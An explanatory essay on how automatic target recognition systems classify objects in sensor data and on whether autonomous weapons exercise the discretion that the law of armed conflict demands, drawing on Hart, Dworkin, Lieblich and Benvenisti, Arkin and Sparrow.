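# Automatic target recognition and the ethics of machine discretion

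## How a machine comes to treat something as a target

An automatic target recognition (ATR) system, or recogniser, is software that sorts objects in sensor data into classes such as "tank" or "truck". The data may come from radar, sonar, ordinary cameras or infrared cameras, which detect heat. Some recognisers mark what they find on a screen, and a person decides what to do next. Others are part of a weapon that fires on the result. The ethical dispute is about how much of the judgement in an attack people may leave to such software, and it is hard to follow without knowing roughly how the sorting works.

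The technique grew out of the skill of early radar operators, who listened to the returning signal as sound and, with training, could tell a good deal about the object that had reflected it. Weapons with their own sensors followed. In May 1943 American forces first used in combat the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that homed in on German submarines with underwater microphones. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, counts Fido as the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions in the attack itself. Work also defends such weapons on their record in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). According to the legal scholar Aurel Sari, armed forces have so far used automatic weapons mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*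 (2026), Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places.

### One vehicle on a road

Suppose a drone with an infrared camera flies over a road, and a pickup truck comes into view.

The camera turns heat into a grid of numbers, one for each point in the picture. The truck's engine produces high numbers, and so may a patch of sun-warmed tarmac. The grid contains no information about who is driving or why. In the next step, detection, the software picks out patches that differ from their surroundings, which may include a cow, a generator and the truck.

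Then the software classifies each patch. Older recognisers compare it with a library of signatures, or recorded patterns from known objects. Many newer ones use a neural network, a program that developers adjust on labelled pictures until its answers mostly match the labels. Either method can produce a score for each class. In an invented example, the truck might get 0.71 for "military truck" and 0.24 for "civilian truck". The 0.71 measures how strongly the patch resembles the examples labelled "military truck". It is easy to misread as meaning that about seven in ten such vehicles are military, which is justified only if testers have checked the scores against known vehicles in similar conditions.

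The software compares the score with a decision threshold, the score above which a recogniser reports a target. With the threshold at 0.7, the truck in the picture counts as a target, but at 0.8 it does not. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which are reports of a target where there is none, but makes the system miss more real targets. Engineers can improve the sensor or the classifier, but somebody still has to choose the threshold for a given system.

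In aided target recognition, the recogniser advises a person by drawing a box around the truck on an operator's screen. If the recogniser is instead part of an autonomous weapon, the weapon attacks the truck, which armed forces call an engagement. All the earlier steps can be identical in both cases.

Recognition is one part of a wider task, target acquisition: detecting, identifying and locating a target well enough to use a weapon against it.

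### Detection, recognition, identification

Engineers' exact definitions of these words go back to John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army. In 1957 and 1958 he had volunteers look at scale models of targets through image intensifiers, devices that brighten a dim scene, and measured how much detail they needed for each task. He measured detail in cycles, each made up of one dark stripe and the light stripe next to it. The more cycles a viewer can tell apart across the width of the target, the sharper the image. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives the figures he presented in 1958 for the detail at which observers had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each task.

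| Level | Cycles across the target | What the observer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 ± 0.25 | An object of military significance is there |
| Orientation | 1.4 ± 0.35 | Which way it faces |
| Recognition | 4.0 ± 0.8 | Its class, such as jeep or tank |
| Identification | 6.4 ± 1.5 | Which member of the class it is |

So the pickup is a blob at one cycle, a truck at about four, and a particular model of truck at six or seven. An equation that descends from a 1974 paper by Johnson and his colleague Lawson gives the chance of detection for other amounts of detail. If N is the number of cycles across the target and N₅₀ is the number that gives even odds, then with unlimited time to look

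P = (N/N₅₀)^E / (1 + (N/N₅₀)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N₅₀).

If a certain amount of detail gives an observer a 50 per cent chance of making out a target, half as much gives a chance of about 11 per cent and twice as much gives about 94 per cent. A modest increase in distance or haze can therefore take an observer from near-certainty to guesswork.

Johnson meant the figures as a rough guide for his own branch, and knew that they would shift with viewing angle and with the contrast the equipment could reproduce. Erickson and Hemingway reported in 1970 that observers also identified similar vehicles better against foliage than against sand. In a 1969 study of letters and symbols, they had found individual scores ranging from 50 to 97 per cent. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that models of target detection still mostly leave out such differences between people. Johnson's terms are still used,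 but his criteria describe human vision. Software working on the same picture may fail at different points, so his figures are a poor guide to how much detail it needs.

His ladder also leaves out who is using a vehicle, which is the question that matters most in an attack. Identification, the top rung, gives only the vehicle's model. A farmer and a militia may drive the same model, and a sharper image will not distinguish them if they look the same. The bottom rung is described as detecting an object "of military significance", but a blob one cycle wide can hardly show this. Observers in a laboratory full of model targets could presumably take it for granted, but observers watching a road could not.

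### Target profiles and the choices behind them

A weapon that fires on sensor data needs a fixed link between what its sensors detect and the use of force. In a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes, Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, calls this link a target profile, meaning the set of sensed conditions under which a system treats something as a target. Someone using a gun or an ordinary bomb decides where and when to use force, whereas someone using a profile-based weapon decides what kind of thing it will strike, and the sensor readings determine the place and time.

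Landmines are the simplest example. An anti-personnel mine may have the profile "weight above 10 kilograms", and an anti-vehicle mine "weight above 150 kilograms". The designers of the anti-personnel mine meant it for enemy soldiers, but children, cattle and cars also meet the condition, and the mine has no way to distinguish them from soldiers. Any profile uses what the sensor can register to stand in for a category that people understand in much richer terms. Software can make a profile far more specific, but even one built on the sound of a particular enemy ship, which may match almost nothing else, is still a stand-in.

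People have therefore made several decisions before the pickup truck ever enters the picture.

People choose the class of objects that a weapon treats as targets, but that class can be broader than they intend. Article 36 gives the example of a commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles and uses a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines in general. The weapon's target profile also matches any civilian car with a warm engine.

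Developers also choose the training data. They decide whether to label a pickup with a gun mounted on the back as a "military truck", and whether to include pickups that carry only sacks of grain. Real pictures of an enemy's vehicles are scarce, so some developers train on computer-generated ones. If developers test a heat-seeking profile only on armoured vehicles, they don't learn what else will trigger it, and it is misleading to tell a commander that the weapon "targets armoured vehicles". Machine learning makes such gaps in testing harder to notice, because the features that cause a false match may mean nothing to a person.

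Setting the threshold is another such decision. Whoever sets it has to balance missed targets against false alarms, and how bad each is depends on where the weapon will operate.

What the weapon hits also depends on the area and time of the search. Suppose the engine-heat weapon carries one warhead and searches a district holding two military vehicles and eight civilian ones, all with warm engines. If it is equally likely to meet any of them first, it has a one in five chance of hitting a military vehicle. Over a desert track with only the two military vehicles on it, the same weapon would not hit a civilian one. The profile and the software are the same in both cases, and only the commander's choice of place and hour differs. Searching for longer has a similar effect to searching a larger area, since more vehicles drive in.

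CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that entered service in 1979, listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships. According to Work, its risk of hitting the wrong thing was extremely low, largely because there were no civilian objects under water and friendly submarines knew where the mines lay. By contrast, the LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon for finding missile launchers, could search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials worried that unintended attacks would become more likely as it searched a larger area or for longer. A better classifier would have eased that worry without removing it.

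### Who decides to use force

Recognisers are used in several kinds of system. One is the decision-support system, which informs or recommends a targeting decision but applies no force itself. Aided target recognition is a narrow case of this. Project Maven, an American programme, applies machine learning to drone video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects, and passes the results to human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Sari writes that at least one layer of human decision separates such a system's output from any physical effect, but that some automated processes may leave the operator little to do except confirm.

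An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons and the International Committee of the Red Cross both define it in nearly these words. The word "selects" is ambiguous. If a person sends a weapon to find any tank in a valley, the person has selected a category and the weapon has matched a particular tank to it, so either could be said to have selected the target. Under US policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person chose the specific target or group of targets. The CBU-105, a bomb the United States used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds an armoured vehicle on its own. The Pentagon calls the bomb semi-autonomous because a person picked the group. If the bomb searched for groups itself, it would be an autonomous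 weapon, even with the same submunitions.

Tan's (2026) *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. The official wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language Bloomberg report in Formosa Deportiva.

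A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a person in the loop, the system performs a step and then waits until someone acts. With a person on the loop, the system can complete the attack by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement after activation, as with CAPTOR. Operators can switch the same machine between these arrangements. A person in or on the loop has an opportunity to intervene, but may lack the time or information to use it.

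Work says that the US directive does not demand a person in or on the loop, though many readers believe it does. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets up a process for senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy.

The Pentagon has since revised its targeting doctrine, which is a separate document. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of the Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. A chapter on the future describes an expected shift from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are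 compatible if the official was describing present practice.

### Phalanx

Phalanx, the best-known automatic weapon, is a radar-guided gun on the deck of a warship that shoots down missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. It went into production in 1978 and onto its first ship, the USS *Coral Sea*, in 1980. More than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. *MK 15* (2021), a U.S. Navy fact sheet, lists the functions the gun performs by itself: searching, detecting, evaluating, tracking, firing, and assessing whether it has destroyed the target.

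Speed is the reason for the automation. In January 2024 Houthi forces fired a missile from Yemen that came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it, as an official confirmed in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The missile was then seconds from impact, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A crew that had to discuss each shot would probably fire too late to save the ship.

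Phalanx's target profile is mostly about motion. Broadly, the system checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. The profile describes a threat but doesn't include whose object it is. Few innocent objects fit it at sea during an attack, but some come close in peacetime. An online video shows a Phalanx swinging its barrel to follow a passing Boeing 737 while sailors jokingly tell it "no". The crew's choice of mode protected the airliner. TWZ's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* judges that the plane was in no real danger, because Phalanx has a manual mode and a semi-automatic mode that needs approval to fire, and crews use the fully automatic mode only in particular combat situations.

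During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri*, under threat from an Iraqi missile, released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar. The Phalanx fired, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri* but injured nobody. In 1996, a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts that people first blamed a mechanical failure but later found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

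### The targeting cycle and the law

Phalanx works in a few seconds and protects one ship. Most planned attacks go through a much longer procedure, the targeting cycle, and a recogniser may play a part at any stage. In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, political leaders first decide which sets of targets planners may consider. Analysts then find and describe candidates, check the intelligence behind them, and pass them on for review of whether each is a lawful target and whether attacking it would fit the rules of engagement. Candidates that pass go onto lists, one of which restricts attacks. Other candidates go onto a no-strike list. Planners rank the approved targets and estimate the likely harm to civilians. Finally, the attacking unit must make a positive identification, confirming that the object in front of it is the one the planners approved. (Johnson's "identification" required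 only the type of vehicle.) Target selection is this whole process of narrowing many candidates to one in stages. When a target appears without warning, people apply the same tests in a compressed form. Existing systems automate particular tasks in the cycle, but none automates all of it.

The law of armed conflict governs every stage. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The rule of precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The law also protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender,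 capture, wounds or sickness.

None of these rules is written in terms of engine heat or scores. To apply them to the pickup truck, someone has to infer from a warm patch in an infrared picture what the vehicle is for, and then judge whether destroying it is worth the risk to the family in the car behind. The engine's temperature is a measurement, and comparing 0.71 with 0.7 is arithmetic, although somebody chose the 0.7. A label on a training picture may record a fact, or an opinion about farmers and militias that a contractor formed in an office a year earlier. Which steps between the camera and the attack call for judgement, and which need only measurement?

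## What discretion is, and whether a recogniser exercises it

Legal philosophers use "discretion" to mean choice that the rules leave open and that someone makes by judging the particular case. A magistrate exercises it when choosing a sentence, and an official does when deciding whether to grant a licence. If a recogniser does the same when it reports a pickup truck as a target, armies delegate to it much as they delegate to a junior officer. If it does not, either a person exercised the discretion at some other point or nobody exercised it at all.

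### Hart's dinner party

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, discussed discretion in a talk to a Harvard discussion group in 1956. Few people knew of the text until the Harvard Law Review published it as *Discretion* (2013). Hart suspected that his colleagues' main difficulty was working out what they were asking, so he first asked simply what discretion is.

Hart placed discretion between two other ways of choosing, and thought it misleading to call either of them discretion. One is following a taste, as when someone takes a martini rather than a sherry because she likes it better, and nobody expects her to defend the choice on principle. The other is applying a rule that settles exactly what to do, as when someone stands when the national anthem is played.

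Hart's main example is a young hostess choosing knives for her first dinner party. The old silver ones look splendid, but they are heavy and blunt, and one of the guests is an elderly judge with shaky hands. She wants a handsome table and comfortable guests. No rule tells her how much of one to give up for the other, and she can't be sure how either choice will turn out. She thinks it over and consults an experienced friend, who advises the second-best set. People would more naturally call her decision wise or unwise than right or wrong. If someone challenges it, she can explain what she considered and how she balanced it. Hart called this justification, and a choice can be justified in this sense even if the party goes badly. If the party goes well, she can also point to that, which he called vindication.

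Hart also explained why better rules would never remove the need for such choices. Rule-makers do not know all the facts that will come up, and they have not fully settled their own aims. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, thinking of cars and buses, and a child arrives in an electric toy car that is rather fast and a little dangerous to the old. More careful drafting could not have settled this case, because nobody had foreseen the toy or decided how much peace in the park to give up for the child's fun.

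Hart distinguished express discretion, which lawmakers hand over openly, from tacit discretion, which appears when a rule that looked complete gives no single answer. Both arise in targeting. In *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, Dajović counts the application of broad standards such as due care as express discretion. The proportionality rule looks like another such standard, since no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive" for a given military advantage. Deciding whether a man driving food to fighters is taking a direct part in the hostilities is more like tacit discretion. It resembles Hart's question of whether a rule banning vehicles from a park covers a toy car.

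### Dworkin's sergeant

In *The Model of Rules*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished three senses in which people use the word "discretion", two weak and one strong.

Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order sets the standard, but the sergeant has to judge who meets it, so he has discretion in one weak sense. An umpire has discretion in the other weak sense if nobody can overturn the call. The sergeant has strong discretion if the lieutenant tells him to take any five men he likes, because the order then sets no standard for the choice. Others may still criticise him for choosing stupidly or spitefully.

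Dworkin used these distinctions against Hart, arguing that legal principles still bind judges when no rule settles a case. Shiner holds that his argument fails. The three senses of discretion are useful whether or not Dworkin was right about judges.

Comparing the pickup's score of 0.71 with the threshold of 0.7 takes no judgement, because only one result is possible. The standard that people care about, "military vehicle", does take judgement to apply, as "most experienced" does, but the software applies a numerical stand-in for it.

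Strong discretion describes the recogniser no better. The developers may never have settled whether a pickup with an empty gun mount and a load of grain counts as military. The software will still score the truck, and its output fills a gap that people left. But nobody can sensibly accuse the recogniser of choosing carelessly or out of spite, as they could the sergeant. Those complaints apply to the people who built, tested or used it.

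A recogniser comes closest to having the umpire's kind of discretion. If nobody reviews its result before the weapon fires, that result is final. The comparison is inexact because Dworkin had in mind authority that an institution grants to an official, but this finality may explain why people so readily say that the machine "decides". An autonomous weapon can have the final say on a target without using judgement as the sergeant does when he thinks about his men. In aided target recognition, a person keeps the final say, at least formally.

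Here too, one of Hart's two defences of a choice can be available without the other. Testers can vindicate a recogniser by its record. An engineer may also be able to trace how particular features produced a score, but the trace won't show why those features should count for or against killing someone.

### The duty not to decide in advance

If the recogniser has no discretion in Hart's sense, does the law require that somebody have it at the moment of attack? The legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue that it does. They were dissatisfied with both sides of the existing debate. People who judge autonomous weapons by results can always imagine a better machine. People who object on principle have to accept that more civilians should die merely to keep a machine out of the process, and they appeal to due process without showing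 why it applies in war. Lieblich and Benvenisti try to supply the missing step. Their argument has four premises:

1. Modern war is an exercise of administrative power by a state over individuals.
2. Whoever holds such power must consider each case and must not fix the decisions in advance.
3. In war, this duty is part of the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and it lasts until the moment of attack.
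4. An autonomous weapon acts at that moment on a program that people fixed beforehand, so using one binds discretion.

Bound discretion is discretion that someone has given up in advance by fixing how future cases will be decided. Lieblich and Benvenisti conclude that autonomous weapons must not make final decisions to target or kill as long as they cannot exercise true discretion.

The premise about administrative power is the most unusual. The Lieber Code, which the United States issued to its army in 1863, treated an enemy country's citizens as enemies subject to the hardships of war. On that view, nobody owed them individual consideration. Lieblich and Benvenisti reply that most wars are now between a state and an armed group, often in a place with no accountable government. The attacking state may be the only body able to protect the residents, so it starts to resemble an authority governing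 them. They also argue from the equal worth of citizens and foreigners. A European directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to legally significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It is hard to see how a state that protects its own citizens this way could let a machine decide whether foreigners die.

If the argument had to drop a premise, the analogy with administration would go first, because it fits some wars much better than others. It fits the large-scale war between Russia and Ukraine since 2022 poorly, because both countries have working governments and an artillery crew shelling a trench is not governing the people in it. The analogy turns the treaty duty of constant care into a duty to think again about each case. Without the analogy, the treaty duty would remain, but a lawyer could read it as a duty to be careful, which planners and designers might meet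 by preparing well.

The rule against deciding in advance comes from ordinary administrative law, where an official acts unlawfully by "fettering" a discretion with a rigid policy. Lieblich and Benvenisti cite *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a House of Lords case that is less strict than their argument needs. The ministry refused the company a grant for gas cylinders it had bought at about £20 each, because ministry policy excluded items costing less than £25. The Lords let the refusal stand, holding that a ministry could apply a firm threshold provided it would still listen to anyone with something new to say. An autonomous weapon does not meet that condition, because the person in front of it cannot put their case to anyone.

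Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty source of the duty of constant care, covers both planning an attack and carrying it out. Lieblich and Benvenisti therefore require discretion until the last moment before someone pulls the trigger. With no human in the loop, only the weapon could exercise discretion at that point, and they say it cannot because it lacks metacognition, the ability to think about its own thinking. On their account, a program keeps applying a rule even where a person could notice that the rule does not fit the case.

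Soldiers under orders complicate this argument. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described an order as a reason to act that also excludes the soldier's own weighing of the reasons. If that is right, an infantryman told to fire on a building isn't exercising administrative discretion either, and he looks more like the machine. He still differs from it because he must refuse a manifestly unlawful order and can stop if children walk out. Even so, much of the duty to weigh the case seems to fall on whoever gave the order.

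### Respect and good decisions

Lieblich and Benvenisti give two reasons for the duty to exercise discretion. The first is respect. An authority that decides whether someone lives owes that person consideration of his or her own case, and a preset process treats the person only as a factor. The second is that discretion leads to better decisions. They cite Hart for the point that people cannot foresee complicated situations, and conclude that an authority that never adjusts will decide badly in the long run, even if it decides well in some cases.

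An episode from August 2007 supports the point about quality. Colonel David Sullivan was overseeing American drone flights over Afghanistan from a base outside Las Vegas when one of his pilots found four men on a hilltop at two in the morning, well placed to ambush an American raid. There were no reports of friendly troops on the hill, the people in the control room took the men for insurgents, and the pilot began the ten-minute launch sequence. Then Sullivan noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups, which in his experience Taliban fighters would not do. He stopped the strike with minutes to spare, and the men turned out to be American soldiers. Anderson (2010), in *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?*, tells the story to show what machines lack. Nobody would have thought to list push-ups as a reason to hold fire. However, the people in the control room also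 had discretion and nearly killed the four men, and magazines publish stories like this because they end well.

The appeal to respect is too broad. An artillery crew does not consider anyone in the trench individually, so the principle either condemns much lawful warfare or must be narrowed to cases where an attacker could have looked at the person and arranged not to. The appeal to quality depends on results that can be tested. Lieblich and Benvenisti object that guesses about future technology cannot settle the debate, but the claim that fixed patterns decide badly in the long run is also a forecast, and tests could count against it. A fixed pattern probably does better than a crew against a missile seconds from a ship.

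### Four replies

According to Lieblich and Benvenisti, Schmitt and Thurnher argue in *Out of the loop* (2013) that the weapon already contains human discretion because people programmed it. Lieblich and Benvenisti reply that this is the problem, since the programmer decided before the case arose. They are right, because whoever set the recogniser's threshold at 0.7 knew nothing about a particular pickup it would later assess, or about the family in the car behind it.

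*The deploying commander exercised it.* Lieblich and Benvenisti also find this reply in Schmitt and Thurnher, and they answer it with a dilemma. If the commander can't predict what the weapon will do, deploying it is not a judgement about the people it will hit. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. If the commander can foresee exactly what the weapon will do, it must be too simple to meet the law's complex demands. And if someone can adjust it up to the last minute, it may not be autonomous.

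The claim about simple weapons does not hold. The CAPTOR mine was simple and fairly predictable, and the navy put it where there were hardly any civilians to hit. Without foreseeing each engagement, it can be enough for a commander to know what kinds of thing the weapon will strike and that nothing else of those kinds will be in the area during the attack. A commander can know this about a small patch of sea or a desert track for ten minutes, but hardly about an inhabited area as large as the LOCAAS could search.

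Lieblich and Benvenisti themselves have to rely on time and place to explain why shells are acceptable, since a gunner can't call a shell back either. They answer that the time between firing and impact is negligible, so circumstances are very unlikely to change in a way that calls for fresh judgement. That time is long for mines, and they accept that mines may be indiscriminate because mines bind discretion. They add that a commander knows a mine is dumb and will use it warily, but may be tempted to rely on a sophisticated weapon for judgement it does not have. These arguments are plausible, but they make the difference between a shell and an autonomous weapon one of degree. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more, and so binds discretion more than a weapon that searches for thirty seconds.

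A designer could program the weapon to freeze in situations it cannot resolve, but Lieblich and Benvenisti answer that recognising a situation as complex is itself a decision that takes discretion. They are right about the cases that matter most. Software can easily hold fire when two scores are close, say 0.51 for "military truck" and 0.46 for "civilian truck". It will not hold fire when a farmer's pickup scores 0.95 for "military truck" because the militia drives the same model.

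Their answer shows that a rule for freezing does not restore discretion. Such a rule may still prevent many wrongful attacks and so save lives, and it does little harm when nobody is under threat.

Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that attacking combatants can require judgement even where no civilians are present, such as in a desert or on the open sea. Even if soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants at any time because of their status, the usual moral justification is that combatants are a threat, and an individual soldier may no longer be one. They also point to a growing argument for capture. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that forces should, where possible, arrest civilians who take part in hostilities rather than kill them. Some scholars want a similar duty towards soldiers, though Lieblich and Benvenisti concede that this may not yet be law.

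The reply rests on existing law, which protects anyone who is hors de combat, so it does not need the disputed duty to capture. A soldier can become hors de combat at any moment, in a desert as well as in a city. This includes the crew of a tank, but a missile or an uncrewed boat has nobody on board who could surrender. If no one else is nearby either, the objection loses most of its force.

### Does learning change the argument?

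Lieblich and Benvenisti wrote of "pre-programmed algorithms", which suggests rules that a programmer typed out. Nobody wrote down the rule that a neural network uses to separate military trucks from civilian ones. But developers normally fix the network before they field it. From then on, the same picture, processed in the same way, should get the same score, so the discretion is bound as firmly as it would be by typed rules.

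When a recogniser learns from data, it is harder to say that the programmer exercised the discretion, because no programmer considered the features that produce a given result. The contractors who labelled the training pictures made thousands of small judgements, but the network combines those judgements in ways that no contractor chose. The commander is also in a worse position, because it is harder to predict how the weapon will respond to unfamiliar objects.

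The argument from the quality of decisions may be somewhat weaker here, because a network can give a sensible answer about a vehicle that resembles nothing on any written list. This reduces the first of Hart's two problems, ignorance of future facts. It helps much less with the second, unsettled aims. If nobody has decided whether a truck carrying both ammunition and refugees is worth attacking, there is no correct label for the network to learn.

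A system that kept learning in the field would not be fixed in advance, but nobody would have tested the version that fired. Systems built on language models can write out considerations on each side before answering, which at least looks more like what the hostess does than like applying a threshold. It is disputed whether these written reasons produce the answer. Lieblich and Benvenisti made their conclusion conditional on what machines can do, so it would not apply to a machine with real metacognition.

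### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known attempt to put the rules themselves into software. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) recounts that he justifies the attempt by citing an official survey of American soldiers returning from Iraq, some of whom were tolerant of abuse and torture. Arkin thinks a machine might break the law less often than people do because it has no anger or fear, and he asks only that it improve on them.

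In 2009 Ronald Arkin finished a three-year project for the US Army on a program he calls an ethical governor, which reviews each proposed use of lethal force by a robot. In a computer simulation that Anderson describes, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy driving between an apartment building and a religious landmark. The governor's design assumes that other software has already told fighters from civilians correctly. The governor allows fire only inside a "kill zone" that people have marked out, and it must minimise damage there to civilian buildings and anything else that people have exempted.

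The program then runs what Arkin calls the proportionality algorithm. A person has already rated the target's military importance from 0 to 5. The program compares that rating with what each of the drone's weapons can do from each nearby firing position, and may move the drone to reduce the harm. Under its safety distances, the drone may not drop a 500-pound bomb within 2,000 feet of noncombatants unless the target is critical, but it may fire a Hellfire missile at a target 20 feet from them. The governor permits the attack if some combination of weapon and position passes, as one did with the convoy, and otherwise withholds fire. It withheld fire in another simulation, where the enemy fighters had gathered at a funeral and no option would have spared both the civilians and the cemetery.

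People made every important judgement in this procedure before the drone met the convoy. They drew the zone, rated the target, wrote in the exception for critical targets and decided that 20 feet was an acceptable distance between a civilian and an exploding missile. The governor is a very clear case of bound discretion. That clarity has some value because lawyers can read the 20-foot figure and object to it before anyone fires, which they cannot do with a pilot's private sense of what is excessive.

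The governor's dependence on the recogniser is more serious. If the recogniser has labelled a wedding party as a convoy, the governor will choose the least destructive way to attack it. Schieman also doubts that the legal rules can be coded so easily. A computer command names one exact condition and one exact action, whereas "treat people with respect" covers countless situations without listing any. Laws fall somewhere between the two, and people move between general and specific rules so easily that they underestimate how hard this is to do.

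A person might also choose not to make a lawful attack. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues that the law of war permits but does not require force against legitimate targets, and so relies on people's capacity to go beyond the letter of the rules. As Anderson describes it, the governor determines whether an attack is allowed and how to carry it out. Arkin considered the program too rudimentary for field tests, and in 2010 he thought a working version was at least a decade away.

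### A soldier who may be surrendering

The protection for surrender covers anyone who "has clearly expressed an intention to surrender" (Article 36, *Targeting people*, 2019). In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, treats recognising surrender as a hard problem for robots, beginning with perception.

Suppose a soldier climbs out of a trench in front of an armed ground robot. His left arm is in the air. His wounded right arm hangs at his side, with a rifle still on its sling. He is shouting something.

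The recogniser correctly identifies an armed enemy soldier. The governor determines that he is inside the kill zone, that no civilians or protected buildings are nearby, and that a small weapon would be enough. The robot may then shoot him even if he is surrendering, because the procedure so far includes no check for surrender.

A programmer could add a rule that protects anyone with both hands raised, but this man can raise only one. A rule that protects anyone with one hand raised would save him, but it would also protect a soldier who is waving his comrades forward or about to throw a grenade. A rule that protects anyone showing white cloth would also protect fighters wearing bandages. A network trained on pictures of surrendering soldiers would probably do better than any of these rules, but somebody would still have to choose how high its surrender score must be for the robot to hold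 fire. A lower threshold would spare more surrendering men but let more attackers through.

The legal question is what the man has expressed, and posture is only part of the evidence. The rest includes his shouting, whether others are still firing from the trench, and whether men from his unit surrendered in the same way an hour ago. A sentry would put these together much as Hart's hostess did, and might get it wrong. Frightened soldiers do shoot people who are trying to surrender. The robot has an advantage here, which Arkin stresses. It has no right of self-defence, so it can wait or move closer where a human sentry might panic. Lieblich and Benvenisti similarly regard a machine that kills merely to preserve itself as killing in defence of property. An army willing to lose some robots could set them to hold fire at the faintest sign of surrender. That policy would be humane, but people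 would still have made it in advance.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons, lists the inability to read such subtle cues among the critics' objections. Sparrow thinks it can be ethical to use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender if its targets have only a limited opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. Nobody expects a shell to recognise surrender, but a weapon that circles over a trench for six hours gives the men below plenty of time to surrender and no one to accept it. Sparrow expects such weapons to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

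## Whether the judgement must be a human one

Suppose engineers improve the robot at the trench until it spares the man with the wounded arm as often as a good sentry would, and tells a farmer's pickup from a militia's as well as a good soldier. Complaints about its mistakes would then apply equally to the soldier. Many philosophers think it would still be wrong to let the robot kill. They call such objections deontological because the objections do not depend on results. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether these objections are specific to autonomous weapons or apply equally to long-distance weapons that people guide.

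If an objection to machine judgement also condemns artillery fired at map coordinates, its supporters want wars fought differently, not only a ban on robots. It also matters whether the objection covers all targets or only people, and whether it still applies when a person presses the button on a machine's advice, since an army can easily arrange that.

### Moral judgement and written rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two of the best-known objections in 2015. One is that nobody can codify moral judgement, because no list of rules for a machine to follow captures what a person of good judgement knows. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) explains that this objection assumes the makers of an autonomous weapon must program it to replicate human moral judgement. Some philosophers, such as Jonathan Dancy, think that a fact that counts in favour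 of an act in one situation may count against it in another. Even believers in moral rules leave room for judgement. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill wrote that no rule of conduct can be worded so that it needs no exceptions.

Neural networks do not depend on written rules, so the objection seems not to apply to them. But it still applies to questions such as how many civilian deaths are excessive, because people have not agreed on the answers that a network would have to learn.

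The objection is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that a machine could ever match a good soldier in the harder decisions. It also depends on the premise that a weapon must have moral judgement. People accept a torpedo without moral judgement as long as the officer who fires it has that judgement.

The objection applies to any attack that requires judgement, whether the target is a person or a bridge. It doesn't apply to mines and shells, because nobody expects them to exercise judgement. It also doesn't apply to people who take a machine's advice but make the judgement themselves.

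### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection from Purves and his colleagues would apply even if an autonomous weapon imitated a good soldier perfectly. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and would murder its members if he could get away with it. When an army drawn mostly from that group invades his country, he enlists and kills many of the invaders. He obeys every law of war, but enjoys the killing because he hates them. Purves and his colleagues think something is wrong with what he does, even though a decent soldier in his place would have shot the same people. They also imagine a sociopath who keeps to the rules although moral reasons mean nothing to him. On their account, an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it cannot treat anything as a reason for acting, and a government that relied on such weapons would be like one that recruited sociopaths as a matter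 of policy.

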